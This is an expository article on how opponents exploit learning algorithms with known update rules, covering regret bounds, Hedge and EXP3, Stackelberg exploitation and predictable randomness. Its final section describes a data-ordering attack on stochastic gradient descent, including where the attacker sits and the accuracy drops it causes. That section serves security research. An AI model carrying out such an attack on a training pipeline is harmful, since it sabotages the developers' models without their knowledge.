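# How learning agents with known update rules can be exploited, and when regret guarantees protect them

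## What a no-regret guarantee promises

A learning agent in a repeated game chooses an action, sees what it earned, and uses that experience to choose again. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied such agents since the 1950s, mostly to find learning rules that do well whatever the other players do. Researchers have more recently studied them from the opponent's side. An agent usually updates its choices by a fixed rule, so an opponent who knows the rule can plan around it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) observes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already use algorithms for repeated decisions like these, and *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most bidders in Bing's advertising auctions behave much as a no-regret learner would.

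"No regret" is the standard guarantee for a learning rule. Roughly, it means that over a long run the learner earns about as much per round as the single best action in hindsight would have earned if played every round. James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player can achieve this. The same result follows from a theorem on games with vector payoffs that David Blackwell published in 1956. How far the guarantee protects a learner against an opponent who knows its rule depends on exactly how the two earnings being compared are defined.

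### Repeated play

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls the two players the learner and the optimizer. They play T rounds. The learner chooses its actions by applying a fixed update rule to past payoffs. The optimizer knows or has estimated this rule, and plans its whole sequence of play to profit from it.

The payoff table below, from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), lists what each player earns for every pair of actions. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff, and the second is the learner's.

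| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player may also randomize. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, and its payoff is the average over the resulting cells. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In this game, the learner's best response is Left against Up and Right against Down. If the optimizer plays Up with probability p, Left gives the learner p on average and Right gives 1 − p, so the learner's best response switches from Right to Left as p rises past 1/2.

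In a zero-sum game, the two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each such game has a value, the payoff per round that each side can secure against any opponent. Conitzer's table is general-sum. Its cells add up to 2, 3, 0 and 3, and the players' interests partly coincide.

A learner's behaviour is fixed if it uses the same rule in every round to choose an action from the history of play, even if the action changes. For example, follow-the-leader plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Suppose the optimizer plays Up twice and then Down three times. After two rounds, Left would have earned 2 and Right nothing, so the learner plays Left. After four rounds the totals are equal, and after five Right leads by 3 to 2, so the learner switches to Right. Rules that randomize are fixed in the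 same sense, since they use the same formula in every round to turn the history into probabilities, even as those probabilities change.

### External regret

Write u_t(a) for what action a would have paid the learner in round t, given the optimizer's actual move in that round, and a_t for the action the learner took. External regret after T rounds is

R_T = max_a Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t).

A learner's regret after T rounds, R_T, is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff the learner received. A rule is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T on every sequence of payoffs, including those an adversary picks, so that R_T / T tends to zero. Regret can be negative, since a learner that changes its action at the right moments may beat every fixed action.

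Follow-the-leader fails this test. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a sequence with two actions in which, after a small head start for one of them, the payoffs alternate so that the current leader always earns 0 and the other action earns 1. The learner earns next to nothing, while always playing either action would have earned about T/2. Hartline proves that every deterministic rule has worst-case regret of at least 1/2 per round when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because an adversary who can compute the next choice can give that action 0 and all the others 1. Follow-the-leader does very well when each round's payoffs come independently from the same distribution, which is one reason people use it, but against an adversary the learner has to randomize.

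### Hedge, by hand

Hedge, also called multiplicative or exponential weights, is the best-known rule that does so. It plays each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^U, where U is the action's total payoff over earlier rounds and ε > 0 is the learning rate. Many authors write the rule with powers of e instead, which only changes how the learning rate is expressed. As the learning rate goes to infinity, Hedge becomes follow-the-leader (de Rooij et al.).

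Hartline illustrates with ε = 1, so a payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight and a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the optimizer in Conitzer's game plays Up, Up, Down, Down, then Left yields the learner payoffs of 1, 1, 0, 0 and Right yields 0, 0, 1, 1.

| Round | Optimizer's move | Weights of Left and Right | Probability of Left | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
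| 2 | Up | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | Down | 4 and 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | Down | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The learner's expected total payoff is 1.7. Either fixed action would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round. The shortfall arises in the third round, when Hedge gives Left a probability of 4/5 based on the first two rounds, which no longer indicate what the optimizer is doing.

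A learning rate of 1 is far too high for a long run. For payoffs in [0,1] and k actions, Hartline shows that the expected total of Hedge is at least (1 − ε)·OPT − (ln k)/ε, where OPT is the total of the best fixed action. Since OPT cannot exceed T, the regret is at most εT + (ln k)/ε. A high learning rate inflates the first term, because the learner overreacts to noise; a low one inflates the second, because it takes too long to find the good action. The two terms are equal at ε = sqrt(ln k / T), and the regret per round is then at most

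2·sqrt(ln k / T).

With k = 3 and T = 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.0105 and the bound is about 0.021 per round, or 210 in total. With a thousand actions, the bound would rise only to 0.053 per round. The number of rounds matters much more. Halving the per-round bound takes four times as many rounds, and at T = 100 the bound for three actions is 0.21, a fifth of the payoff range, so the guarantee is weak for short interactions.

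The factor of 2 is somewhat loose. De Rooij and colleagues derive a total of sqrt(T ln k / 2), about 74 in the same example, for a better-tuned learning rate. This matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret, so no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate. Both tunings require the learner to know T in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a bound of sqrt(T ln k), about 105 here, for a version that lowers its learning rate over time and doesn't need to know T.

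### What the learner gets to see

All this assumes full information, meaning that after each round the learner sees the payoff every action would have given. With bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it took. A bidder who learns the winning price after an auction can work out what other bids would have earned, but a bidder who learns only whether they won usually cannot.

The standard algorithm for the bandit case, EXP3, runs Hedge on estimated rewards. If the learner took an action that had probability 1/4 and received 0.5, EXP3 records 0.5 / (1/4) = 2 for that action and 0 for all the others. Each estimate is correct on average, but any one of them may be far off, especially for actions that are rarely chosen. EXP3 therefore reserves a small probability for trying every action. Hartline quotes a bound of 2.63·sqrt(k ln k / T) per round for EXP3, which for three actions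 and 10,000 rounds is about 0.048, a little over twice Hartline's bound for Hedge. The bound grows much faster with the number of actions than Hedge's does, because the learner must try each action to learn its reward.

### The mean-based property

Hedge and EXP3 are both mean-based, meaning that they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind the best. This property matters a good deal to an opponent. Braverman and colleagues call a learner γ-mean-based if, whenever one action's total payoff is more than γT behind another's, the learner plays the lagging action with probability at most γ. A rule is mean-based if it meets this condition for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows.

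For example, under Hedge with the learning rate of 0.0105 above, an action 50 points behind the leader is still about 0.6 times as likely to be chosen as the leader, while an action 500 points behind is about 0.5% as likely.

Braverman and colleagues prove that Hedge, EXP3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader are all mean-based. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds a random bonus to each action's total and plays the action with the highest result. (Hartline advises drawing new bonuses every round against an opponent that reacts to the learner, because with a single draw at the start, the proof covers only payoffs that do not depend on the learner's play.) Follow-the-leader is also mean-based, although it is not no-regret. Some no-regret rules are not mean-based, including some that control swap regret, a stricter measure that examines each of the learner's actions separately.

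### What fixed play earns the optimizer

To judge whether an optimizer has exploited a learner, we compare its payoff with what it could have earned without varying its strategy over time. The usual baseline is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the learner best-responds. Formally, it is the maximum of the optimizer's payoff u_O(α, b) over mixed strategies α and learner actions b that are best responses to α.

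In Conitzer's game, if both players move once, simultaneously, the optimizer plays Up, which gives it 1 more than Down in either column. The learner's best response is Left, and each gets 1. If the optimizer can commit to Down beforehand, the learner responds with Right and the optimizer gets 2. If it commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down otherwise, the learner still prefers Right and the optimizer averages 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the probability of Up approaches one half. At exactly one half, the learner is indifferent between Left and Right, and the definition requires it to choose Right. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) breaks such ties in the optimizer's favour, but *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) does not assume that a real learner will do so.

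Instead of formally committing to a mixed strategy, the optimizer can play the same one in every round. A no-regret learner facing that strategy must eventually play a best response nearly all the time, or its regret would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Deng and colleagues conclude that the optimizer can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round in the long run, against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some mix of the learner's other actions always equals or beats it.

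When T is finite, the optimizer faces a trade-off, because the closer it plays to the tie, the more wrong answers the regret bound allows. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the Hedge bound allows a total regret of about 167. If the optimizer plays Up with probability 0.49, each Left adds only 0.02 to the learner's regret, so the learner could play Left in about 8,300 rounds without exceeding the bound. At 0.4, each Left adds 0.2 and the limit falls to about 830 rounds, so a patient optimizer will stay well away from the tie.

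Near the limit, the learner earns about 0.5 per round, half of what it gets when nobody commits. It still has no regret, because neither always playing Left nor always playing Right would have done noticeably better against the optimizer's moves.

### What the comparison leaves out

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes regret in general as a comparison with the best rule in hindsight from a restricted set. For external regret, the set contains k rules, each of which always plays a single action. The guarantee covers only the comparison with these rules, each run against the sequence of moves the optimizer actually made.

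The regret formula does not include the optimizer's earnings. This omission matters more in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum game, where the optimizer loses whatever the learner gains. If the optimizer reverses the four rounds of Hedge worked above, playing Down, Down, Up, Up, the learner still has an expected total of 1.7 and a regret of 0.3, but the optimizer's expected total rises from 4.7 to 7.3.

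The calculation also holds the optimizer's moves fixed when it swaps in another action, even though the optimizer might have played differently against a different learner. In Conitzer's game, if the optimizer knew the learner would play Left in every round, its best response would be Up, and both would earn 1. External regret does not count what the learner loses by not playing this way. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) distinguishes external regret from policy regret, which accounts for the opponent's reaction.

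The best fixed action may also be a poor standard. Over the sequence Up, Up, Down, Down, it earns 2, while a learner that switched after the second round would have earned 4. Hedge earns 0.3 less than the best fixed action and 2.3 less than the switching learner. The literature calls the second kind of shortfall dynamic regret.

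## Opponents that predict the learner's next choice

Hedge's regret bound holds for every sequence of payoffs, as long as the optimizer settles its move before the learner makes its random draw. The learner loses this guarantee if it doesn't randomize or if the optimizer can predict its draws.

### Why deterministic learners fail

Hartline's result on deterministic rules follows from a counting argument. The optimizer computes each of the learner's choices in advance and assigns a reward of 0 to that action and 1 to all the others, so the learner earns nothing in T rounds. If the learner has k actions, it chose at least one of them in at most T/k rounds, which is no more than T/2 because k is at least 2. That action had a reward of 1 in all the other rounds, so playing it throughout would have earned at least T/2. With ten actions, it would have earned at least 9T/10.

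The proof requires only that the rule be deterministic, so a more complicated rule is no safer if the optimizer can run a copy. The optimizer can simulate all T rounds beforehand and write down its moves without watching the game. For this reason, as *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) notes, any guarantee that a deterministic rule has against moves fixed in advance also holds against an opponent that reacts to the learner's choices.

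In an actual game, the payoff table limits what the optimizer can do, and hurting the learner may not benefit the optimizer. It does in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 from the optimizer if the two match and loses 1 if they differ. The game value is 0, which either side can secure by tossing a fair coin, but an optimizer that can predict the learner wins every round. In Conitzer's game, the optimizer could also hold a predictable learner to 0 by answering Left with Down and Right with Up, but it has no reason to, because Up gives it 1 more than Down whatever the learner does. Predicting the learner's next choice therefore doesn't help the optimizer in that game, and any gain has to come from planning over many rounds.

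### Four levels of foresight

Randomizing helps only against some kinds of foresight.

| What the optimizer knows when it picks its move | Hedge's regret bound |
|---|---|
| Only the update rule; it fixes all its moves before play begins | Holds |
| The update rule and the learner's past choices | Holds |
| The learner's current probabilities | Holds |
| The learner's actual choice in this round, or a good prediction of it | Fails, as it does for every algorithm |

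An oblivious opponent fixes its moves in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to earlier rounds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) specifies that an adaptive opponent may use the results of the learner's past random draws but not the current one, and notes that Hedge has sublinear regret against both kinds of opponent.

The proof of Hedge's bound shows why knowing the probabilities doesn't help the optimizer break it. Let W_t be the sum of the weights at the start of round t, so that W_1 = k, and let g_t be the learner's expected payoff in that round, given its probabilities. A payoff of u multiplies an action's weight by (1 + ε)^u, which is at most 1 + εu when u lies between 0 and 1. Averaging over the actions gives

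W_{t+1} ≤ W_t (1 + ε g_t) ≤ W_t e^{ε g_t}.

After T rounds, the sum of the weights is therefore at most k·e^{εG}, where G is the learner's total expected payoff. The sum is also at least (1 + ε)^OPT, the weight of the best action. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + ε) ≥ ε − ε² gives G ≥ (1 − ε)·OPT − (ln k)/ε, the bound Hartline states.

This argument holds however the optimizer chose the payoffs, even if it computed the learner's probabilities exactly. The argument requires only that the learner's draw be independent of the optimizer's current move, because otherwise g_t would not be what the learner earns on average.

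With full information, Hedge's probabilities depend only on past payoffs, which are determined by the optimizer's own past moves. An optimizer that knows the learning rate can therefore compute them without observing any of the learner's choices. Seeing those choices helps an opponent more when the learner reuses its randomness. For example, if follow-the-perturbed-leader draws its random bonuses only once, an opponent can gradually work them out by watching the choices. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* gives a general fix that starts T copies of the algorithm, each with its own random seed, and follows copy t in round t. Nothing the opponent has seen before round t depends on that copy's seed, so the guarantee against oblivious opponents also holds against adaptive ones.

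An adaptive opponent also makes the benchmark depend on the learner's random draws, since different draws lead to different moves by the opponent. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) therefore compares the learner with the best choice picked before play when the opponent is oblivious, and with the best choice in hindsight when it is adaptive. Hedge meets the harder, hindsight comparison because its inequality holds on each sequence separately. Its guarantee still covers only the learner's average payoff over the random draws. Over 10,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner's actual total can have a standard deviation of up to 50 from those draws.

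In matching pennies, an optimizer can gain far more from seeing the learner's actual draw than from knowing only its probabilities. Suppose the optimizer knows Hedge's probabilities and always bets against the likelier side. After one round, Hedge leans slightly towards the side that would have won, the optimizer plays the other side, and the weights are level again. With the learning rate of 0.0083 that Hartline's formula gives for two actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 0.004 in every second round, or 21 in total. No other strategy that uses only the probabilities could make it lose more than about 333 on average. An optimizer that sees the actual draw wins all 10,000 rounds.

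No learning algorithm can do better against an opponent that predicts every choice. The learner's total is −T. The payoffs of always playing heads and always playing tails add up to zero in every round, so one of the two would have earned at least 0, and the learner's regret is at least T. An optimizer can also win with imperfect predictions. If it guesses right with probability q, it wins 2q − 1 per round on average, or 0.5 at 75% accuracy, and the learner's regret grows in proportion to T whenever q stays above one half.

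### Where the randomness comes from

Whether an optimizer can predict the learner's draws depends on the learner's source of random numbers. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, studied players with fewer random bits than rounds. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the analysis to zero-sum games in general. They show that when equilibrium play requires randomizing, players with unlimited computing power both need a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds.

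A computer usually stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a learner plays matching pennies from a 128-bit seed. Each choice the optimizer sees rules out about half the remaining seeds, so after roughly 128 rounds it could in principle identify the seed and win every round from then on. In practice it can't search 2^128 seeds, and it has no feasible shortcut if the generator is cryptographically secure. Hubáček and colleagues prove that this protection depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptography assumes that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Without them, an efficient opponent could beat the game value against any player with too few random bits, although the theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain.

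The more ordinary danger is a leaked seed or a weak random number generator. Publishing the update rule reveals the learner's probabilities, which Hedge can tolerate, but the designer has to keep the generator's state secret.

### The adversarial offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who predicts a buyer's choice with 75% accuracy, which the buyer knows. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Whichever box the buyer chooses contains money with probability 0.25, so the buyer gains 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average from buying it.

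The example is an argument against causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects and holds fixed whatever the action can't influence. Here the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Let p_0, p_1 and p_2 be the buyer's probabilities, before choosing, that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box or the second box. The first box then holds money with probability p_0 + p_2 and the second with probability p_0 + p_1. These add up to 1 + p_0, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Causal decision theory therefore recommends buying a box, because it calculates an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 for the likelier one. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, recommends declining.

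External regret compares the buyer's action with the alternatives while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, which is the same assumption the causal reasoner makes. Suppose the seller repeats the offer many times. To compute the regret, we need to know what she predicts when she is wrong. Assume she predicts the other box if the buyer takes one, and each box equally often if the buyer declines.

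| Buyer's behaviour | Average payoff | Best fixed action against the same boxes | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first box | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| Alternates between the boxes | −$0.25 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Always declines | $0 | $1.625 | $1.625 |
| Tosses a coin the seller can't predict | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

Of the three predictable buyers, the one who declines has the highest external regret, because the seller usually foresees this and fills both boxes. Yet this buyer is the only one of the three who doesn't lose money. If they started taking boxes, the seller would soon predict that too, and the boxes they took would be mostly empty.

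A learner that relies on this bookkeeping makes the same mistake. Suppose Hedge sees the contents of both boxes after every round, and the seller predicts its draws with 75% accuracy. At least one box always holds $3, so the two boxes' payoffs sum to at least $1 per round. The better box therefore averages at least $0.50 in Hedge's records, against 0 for declining, so Hedge keeps buying and loses an average of $0.25 per round. EXP3 sees only its own payoffs. It records an average of −$0.25 for buying and 0 for declining, so it learns to decline except when it explores. EXP3 therefore loses less money than Hedge, despite having less information and higher regret.

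*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a simpler case to show that low regret can be impossible without independent randomness. One option, the safe one, always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise, so the agent can never collect the 1. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 1/2 per round and has a regret of 1/2 per round. Alternating between the two options would reduce its regret to 1/4, but would also reduce its earnings to 1/4.

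Even with independent randomness, minimizing regret can be the wrong aim. In another of their examples, the environment responds to the probability p that the agent chooses action 1. Action 1 has a payoff of 1/4 + p/2, and action 2's payoff is always p/4 higher. The agent's regret is p²/4, which is lowest if it never plays action 1. It then gets 1/4 per round, whereas always playing action 1 would give it 3/4. Hedge drifts towards action 2 and its regret vanishes, as guaranteed, but the guarantee doesn't account for how payoffs would have changed had the agent behaved differently.

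Oesterheld and colleagues propose a different standard, under which the agent tests each hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, and rejects it only if the rewards during the tests fall short of that prediction. The standard uses only rewards the agent has received. In the simpler case above, such an agent learns to take the safe option almost always, though this result holds only in the long run.

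### Replies to the example

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a seller who predicts a buyer's choices even slightly better than chance can exploit a causal decision theorist by adjusting the prize. This answers the defence that nobody could predict a buyer well enough. A seller who is right 51% of the time could put $2.02 in the box instead of $3. The causal reasoner still expects to gain at least a cent from one of the boxes, but loses about a cent on average. People are often this predictable. The paper cites an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict its choices perfectly.

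Another defence is to give the buyer a coin the seller can't predict. Choosing a box by tossing it would earn $0.50 per round, as in the table. But under orthodox causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than taking the better-looking box, so the theory permits a buyer who never randomizes. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes when she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the causal reasoner goes back to choosing a box directly and the original argument applies. Hedge would do better against this seller in repeated play. She empties the boxes because Hedge randomizes, regardless of how the draw comes out, so the regret bound still holds. Declining always pays 0, so Hedge's average loss shrinks to zero.

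In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the version of causal decision theory that relies on beliefs formed before deliberation. He prefers a version on which a choice must look best at the moment of choosing. Taking a box fails this test because the buyer would then expect it to be empty, and declining fails because the buyer would then expect both boxes to be full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided, and profits if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will resolve. Schwarz concedes that no choice is stable if she can foresee this, though he finds declining intuitively better than buying.

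Other replies change how the buyer handles uncertainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causal reasoner could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it, which would lead it to decline to buy. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon appeals to risk aversion in a closely related case, but accepts that it can't fully explain such cases.

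In another version of the example, the loss is certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal reasoner that foresees buying a box on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would cost nothing.

These disputes concern what a rational buyer should do, but the choice of a learning algorithm depends mostly on whether the opponent can predict the learner's individual random draws. An algorithm such as Hedge is safe from this kind of exploitation when the opponent can't predict them. Otherwise, the learner should judge each action by what it earned when the learner took it.

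### Speed of adaptation and the order of moves

An optimizer that can't predict a learner's individual random choices may still be able to rely on the learner to adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that how fast each side adapts relative to the other then determines who effectively moves first. The paper studies a decision-maker, such as a bank or an online platform, facing people who adjust their behaviour to its decision rule. For instance, loan applicants may open several credit cards to raise their credit scores.

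In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the slower side updates once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side comes close to its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side then acts as a Stackelberg leader, since its payoff from an action depends on the faster side's response. They cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create an apparent shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on. The drivers were the leaders because the algorithm reacted faster than they changed their plans.

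The paper proves that if the decision-maker is slower and the people adapting to it have vanishing regret within each epoch, a simple trial-and-error method brings the decision-maker's average loss down to what it would be as leader. The excess loss per epoch shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is now the number of epochs, so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs. The paper also proves that if the decision-maker is faster, average losses converge to those of the game in which the people lead. This requires the people to have vanishing regret even after allowing for how the decision-maker would have responded to other actions, a stronger condition than low external regret. A slow learner that ignores these responses would not get the benefit of leading.

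In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower knows what it is responding to. Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides can also prefer the same order. In their linear regression example, people can shift their features by up to a budget B to raise their predicted outcome. With B = 2 and the true coefficients scaled to length 1, both sides do better when the people lead. The decision-maker's avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the people's gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5. When they lead, the people shift by only 1, because a larger shift would reduce the regression's weight on the features enough to lower their gain. With a budget of 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

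Simulations of logistic regression, with 50,000 epochs of 100 or 200 updates each, gave similar results. Both sides often did better when the people led, but the gap disappeared when manipulation was tightly limited or heavily penalized and most cases were positive. The simulations used artificial data, and the theory assumes the decision-maker can tell how fast the people adapt.

In Conitzer's game, by contrast, each player does better when it adapts more slowly than the other. The learner earns 1 per round, rather than about 0.5, if it plays Left for long stretches and lets the optimizer adapt.

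## Opponents that choose the order of events or alter the feedback

Some opponents can choose the order in which a learner's payoffs arrive, but not the payoffs themselves. Others leave the order unchanged and alter the payoffs that the learner records.

### The same payoffs in three orders

Changing the order of events doesn't change a fixed action's total payoff, which is a sum, but it can change a learner's total, because each of the learner's choices depends on the payoffs that came before.

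Suppose a learner chooses between two actions for 1,000 rounds, and the actions' rewards are (1, 0) in 500 rounds and (0, 1) in the other 500. Always choosing the same action earns 500. If the learner uses follow-the-leader and chooses the first action when the totals are tied, an opponent that knows this can keep its total reward at 0 by alternating (0, 1) and (1, 0), as in de Rooij and colleagues' sequence. If the learner instead broke ties with a fair coin, it would still earn only 250 on average.

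For the other orders, the learner's earnings depend on the size of one action's lead over the other. This lead starts and ends at 0, so it grows in 500 rounds and shrinks in 500. Follow-the-leader earns 1 whenever the lead grows and 0 whenever it shrinks, except in rounds that start tied, where the outcome depends on the tie rule. In a random order, the learner earns 1 in half of the tied rounds on average. The expected number of tied rounds is 4^500 / C(1000, 500) − 1, or about 38.6, where C(1000, 500) is the number of possible orders. The learner therefore expects to earn 500 − 19.3 = 480.7. If all the (1, 0) rounds come first, only the first round starts tied, and the learner earns 500. If they all come last, it earns 499.

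| Order | Best fixed action | Follow-the-leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set against follow-the-leader | 500 | 0 | 496.8 |
| Random (average) | 500 | 480.7 | 496.8 |
| Sorted, (1, 0) first | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |

The Hedge column uses a learning rate of 0.0263, which comes from Hartline's formula for two actions and 1,000 rounds. With this rate, Hartline's bound guarantees at least 460 in every order, because the bound holds for each sequence separately.

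For this set of payoffs, Hedge does much better than the bound. Each time the lead moves from d to d + 1, it must move back at some other time. Over those two rounds, Hedge earns 1 minus the difference between its probabilities of playing the first action at leads d and d + 1. That difference is never more than 0.0065, so over 500 such pairs Hedge loses at most 3.2 to the best fixed action. Follow-the-leader's probability jumps from 0 to 1 around a tie, so an opponent can make it lose a full point per pair.

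An optimizer in Conitzer's game produces exactly these payoffs by playing Up 500 times and Down 500 times. It may prefer one order, for example because it gains from playing in blocks against a mean-based learner in a general-sum game, or from alternating its play in a zero-sum game.

### When chance sets the order

In the random-order model, an adversary picks all the payoffs, which then arrive in random order. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025) places this model between independent draws from a fixed distribution and a fully hostile sequence. Any guarantee that holds for hostile sequences, such as Hedge's, also holds here.

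Shuffled payoffs differ from independent draws because each entry in the list is used only once. If (1, 0) has appeared 320 times and (0, 1) 280 times after 600 rounds of the example, the remaining 400 rounds contain 180 copies of (1, 0) and 220 of (0, 1). The leading action therefore has only a 45% chance of a payoff of 1 in the next round.

The difference between drawing losses independently and shuffling a fixed set of them is usually small, but Bernasconi and colleagues built a learner that fails because of it. Over T rounds, the learner plays the first action as long as that action's losses are all different multiples of 1/T, then switches to follow-the-leader. If the losses are independent draws, one of them soon repeats, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With T = 10,000, this takes at most about 125 rounds on average, so the learner has low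 regret. Suppose instead that the first action's losses are 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1, each appearing once in random order, and the second action always has zero loss. No loss repeats, so the learner stays with the first action and loses about 5,000. The algorithm is contrived, but it shows that a guarantee proved for independent draws may not hold when losses are shuffled.

The repair divides time into blocks of doubling length. At the start of each block, the learner draws at random from the payoffs it has already seen, with repeats allowed, and trains an ordinary algorithm on those draws without incurring real losses. It then plays each action as often as the trained algorithm did. With this method or a simpler version of it, the learner gets close to the regret it would have with independent draws. For a bandit learner that loses 1 each time it changes action, regret over T rounds grows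 as the square root of T when the order is random, and as T^(2/3) when an adversary chooses it. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants.

A random order also allows weaker assumptions about the losses. In online convex optimization, the learner picks a point w, such as the parameters of a model, and then suffers a loss f_t(w). The usual guarantees require every loss function to be convex, or bowl-shaped, but Garber, Korcia and Levy (2020) required only the average of the functions to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least λ everywhere. *Optimal Rates for Random Order Online Optimization* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2021) reports that under this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T if an adversary chooses the order. If the order is random, it reports, Garber and colleagues proved that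 gradient descent has regret of order (dG²/λ³) log T, where d is the number of parameters and G bounds the steepness of each function.

Sherman and colleagues improved this to (G²/λ) log T, plus terms they omit from the rate. With 100 parameters and λ = 0.1, the factor multiplying G² log T falls from 100,000 to 10, again ignoring constants. They also removed the limit on how fast the functions' curvature may change, though each function must still be smooth. Their best algorithm needs memory that grows with T, because it turns the shuffled sequence back into independent draws. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that when every loss is convex and smooth, standard methods do almost as well in random order as with independent draws.

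Bernasconi and colleagues recommend shuffling the data when training a model on a stored dataset, but the guarantee then depends on nobody tampering with the shuffle. This defense isn't available to a player in a game, who can't shuffle an opponent's future moves.

### Data order as an attack on training

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters after each small batch of examples in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. The order of the examples can change the final parameters, even in a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose one example has loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1, and another has loss (θ + 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = −1. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first example moves θ to 0.1 and the second moves it to −0.01. In the opposite order, θ ends at 0.01.

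*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) derives the general version. Over a series of updates with learning rate η, the order of the batches does not affect the part of the total change in the parameters that is proportional to η. The largest part that does depend on the order is proportional to η², and it arises because each update changes the gradients of later batches.

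The attacker sits in the data pipeline, for example in the storage system or the code that samples batches. It doesn't alter any examples or need to see the model. During the first epoch, or pass through the data, it records the examples and trains its own small model on them. From then on, it ranks the examples by that model's loss and delivers them in a harmful order, such as lowest loss first. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four such orders, with batches of 32, for two image datasets and a news-topic dataset.

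| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped into new batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Regrouping does more damage because it can fill a batch with examples that are all easy or all hard, so that no batch resembles the whole dataset. The low figures for images overstate how well the models did under attack, because they come from the first epoch, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, the image models did little better than chance. Reordering whole batches is a less reliable attack. In runs that resampled the data every epoch, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points.

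Attacking a single epoch of training can also have a lasting effect. Shumailov and colleagues ordered a model's batches by increasing loss during its tenth epoch, then let training continue normally. Accuracy was still 3% lower at epoch 100.

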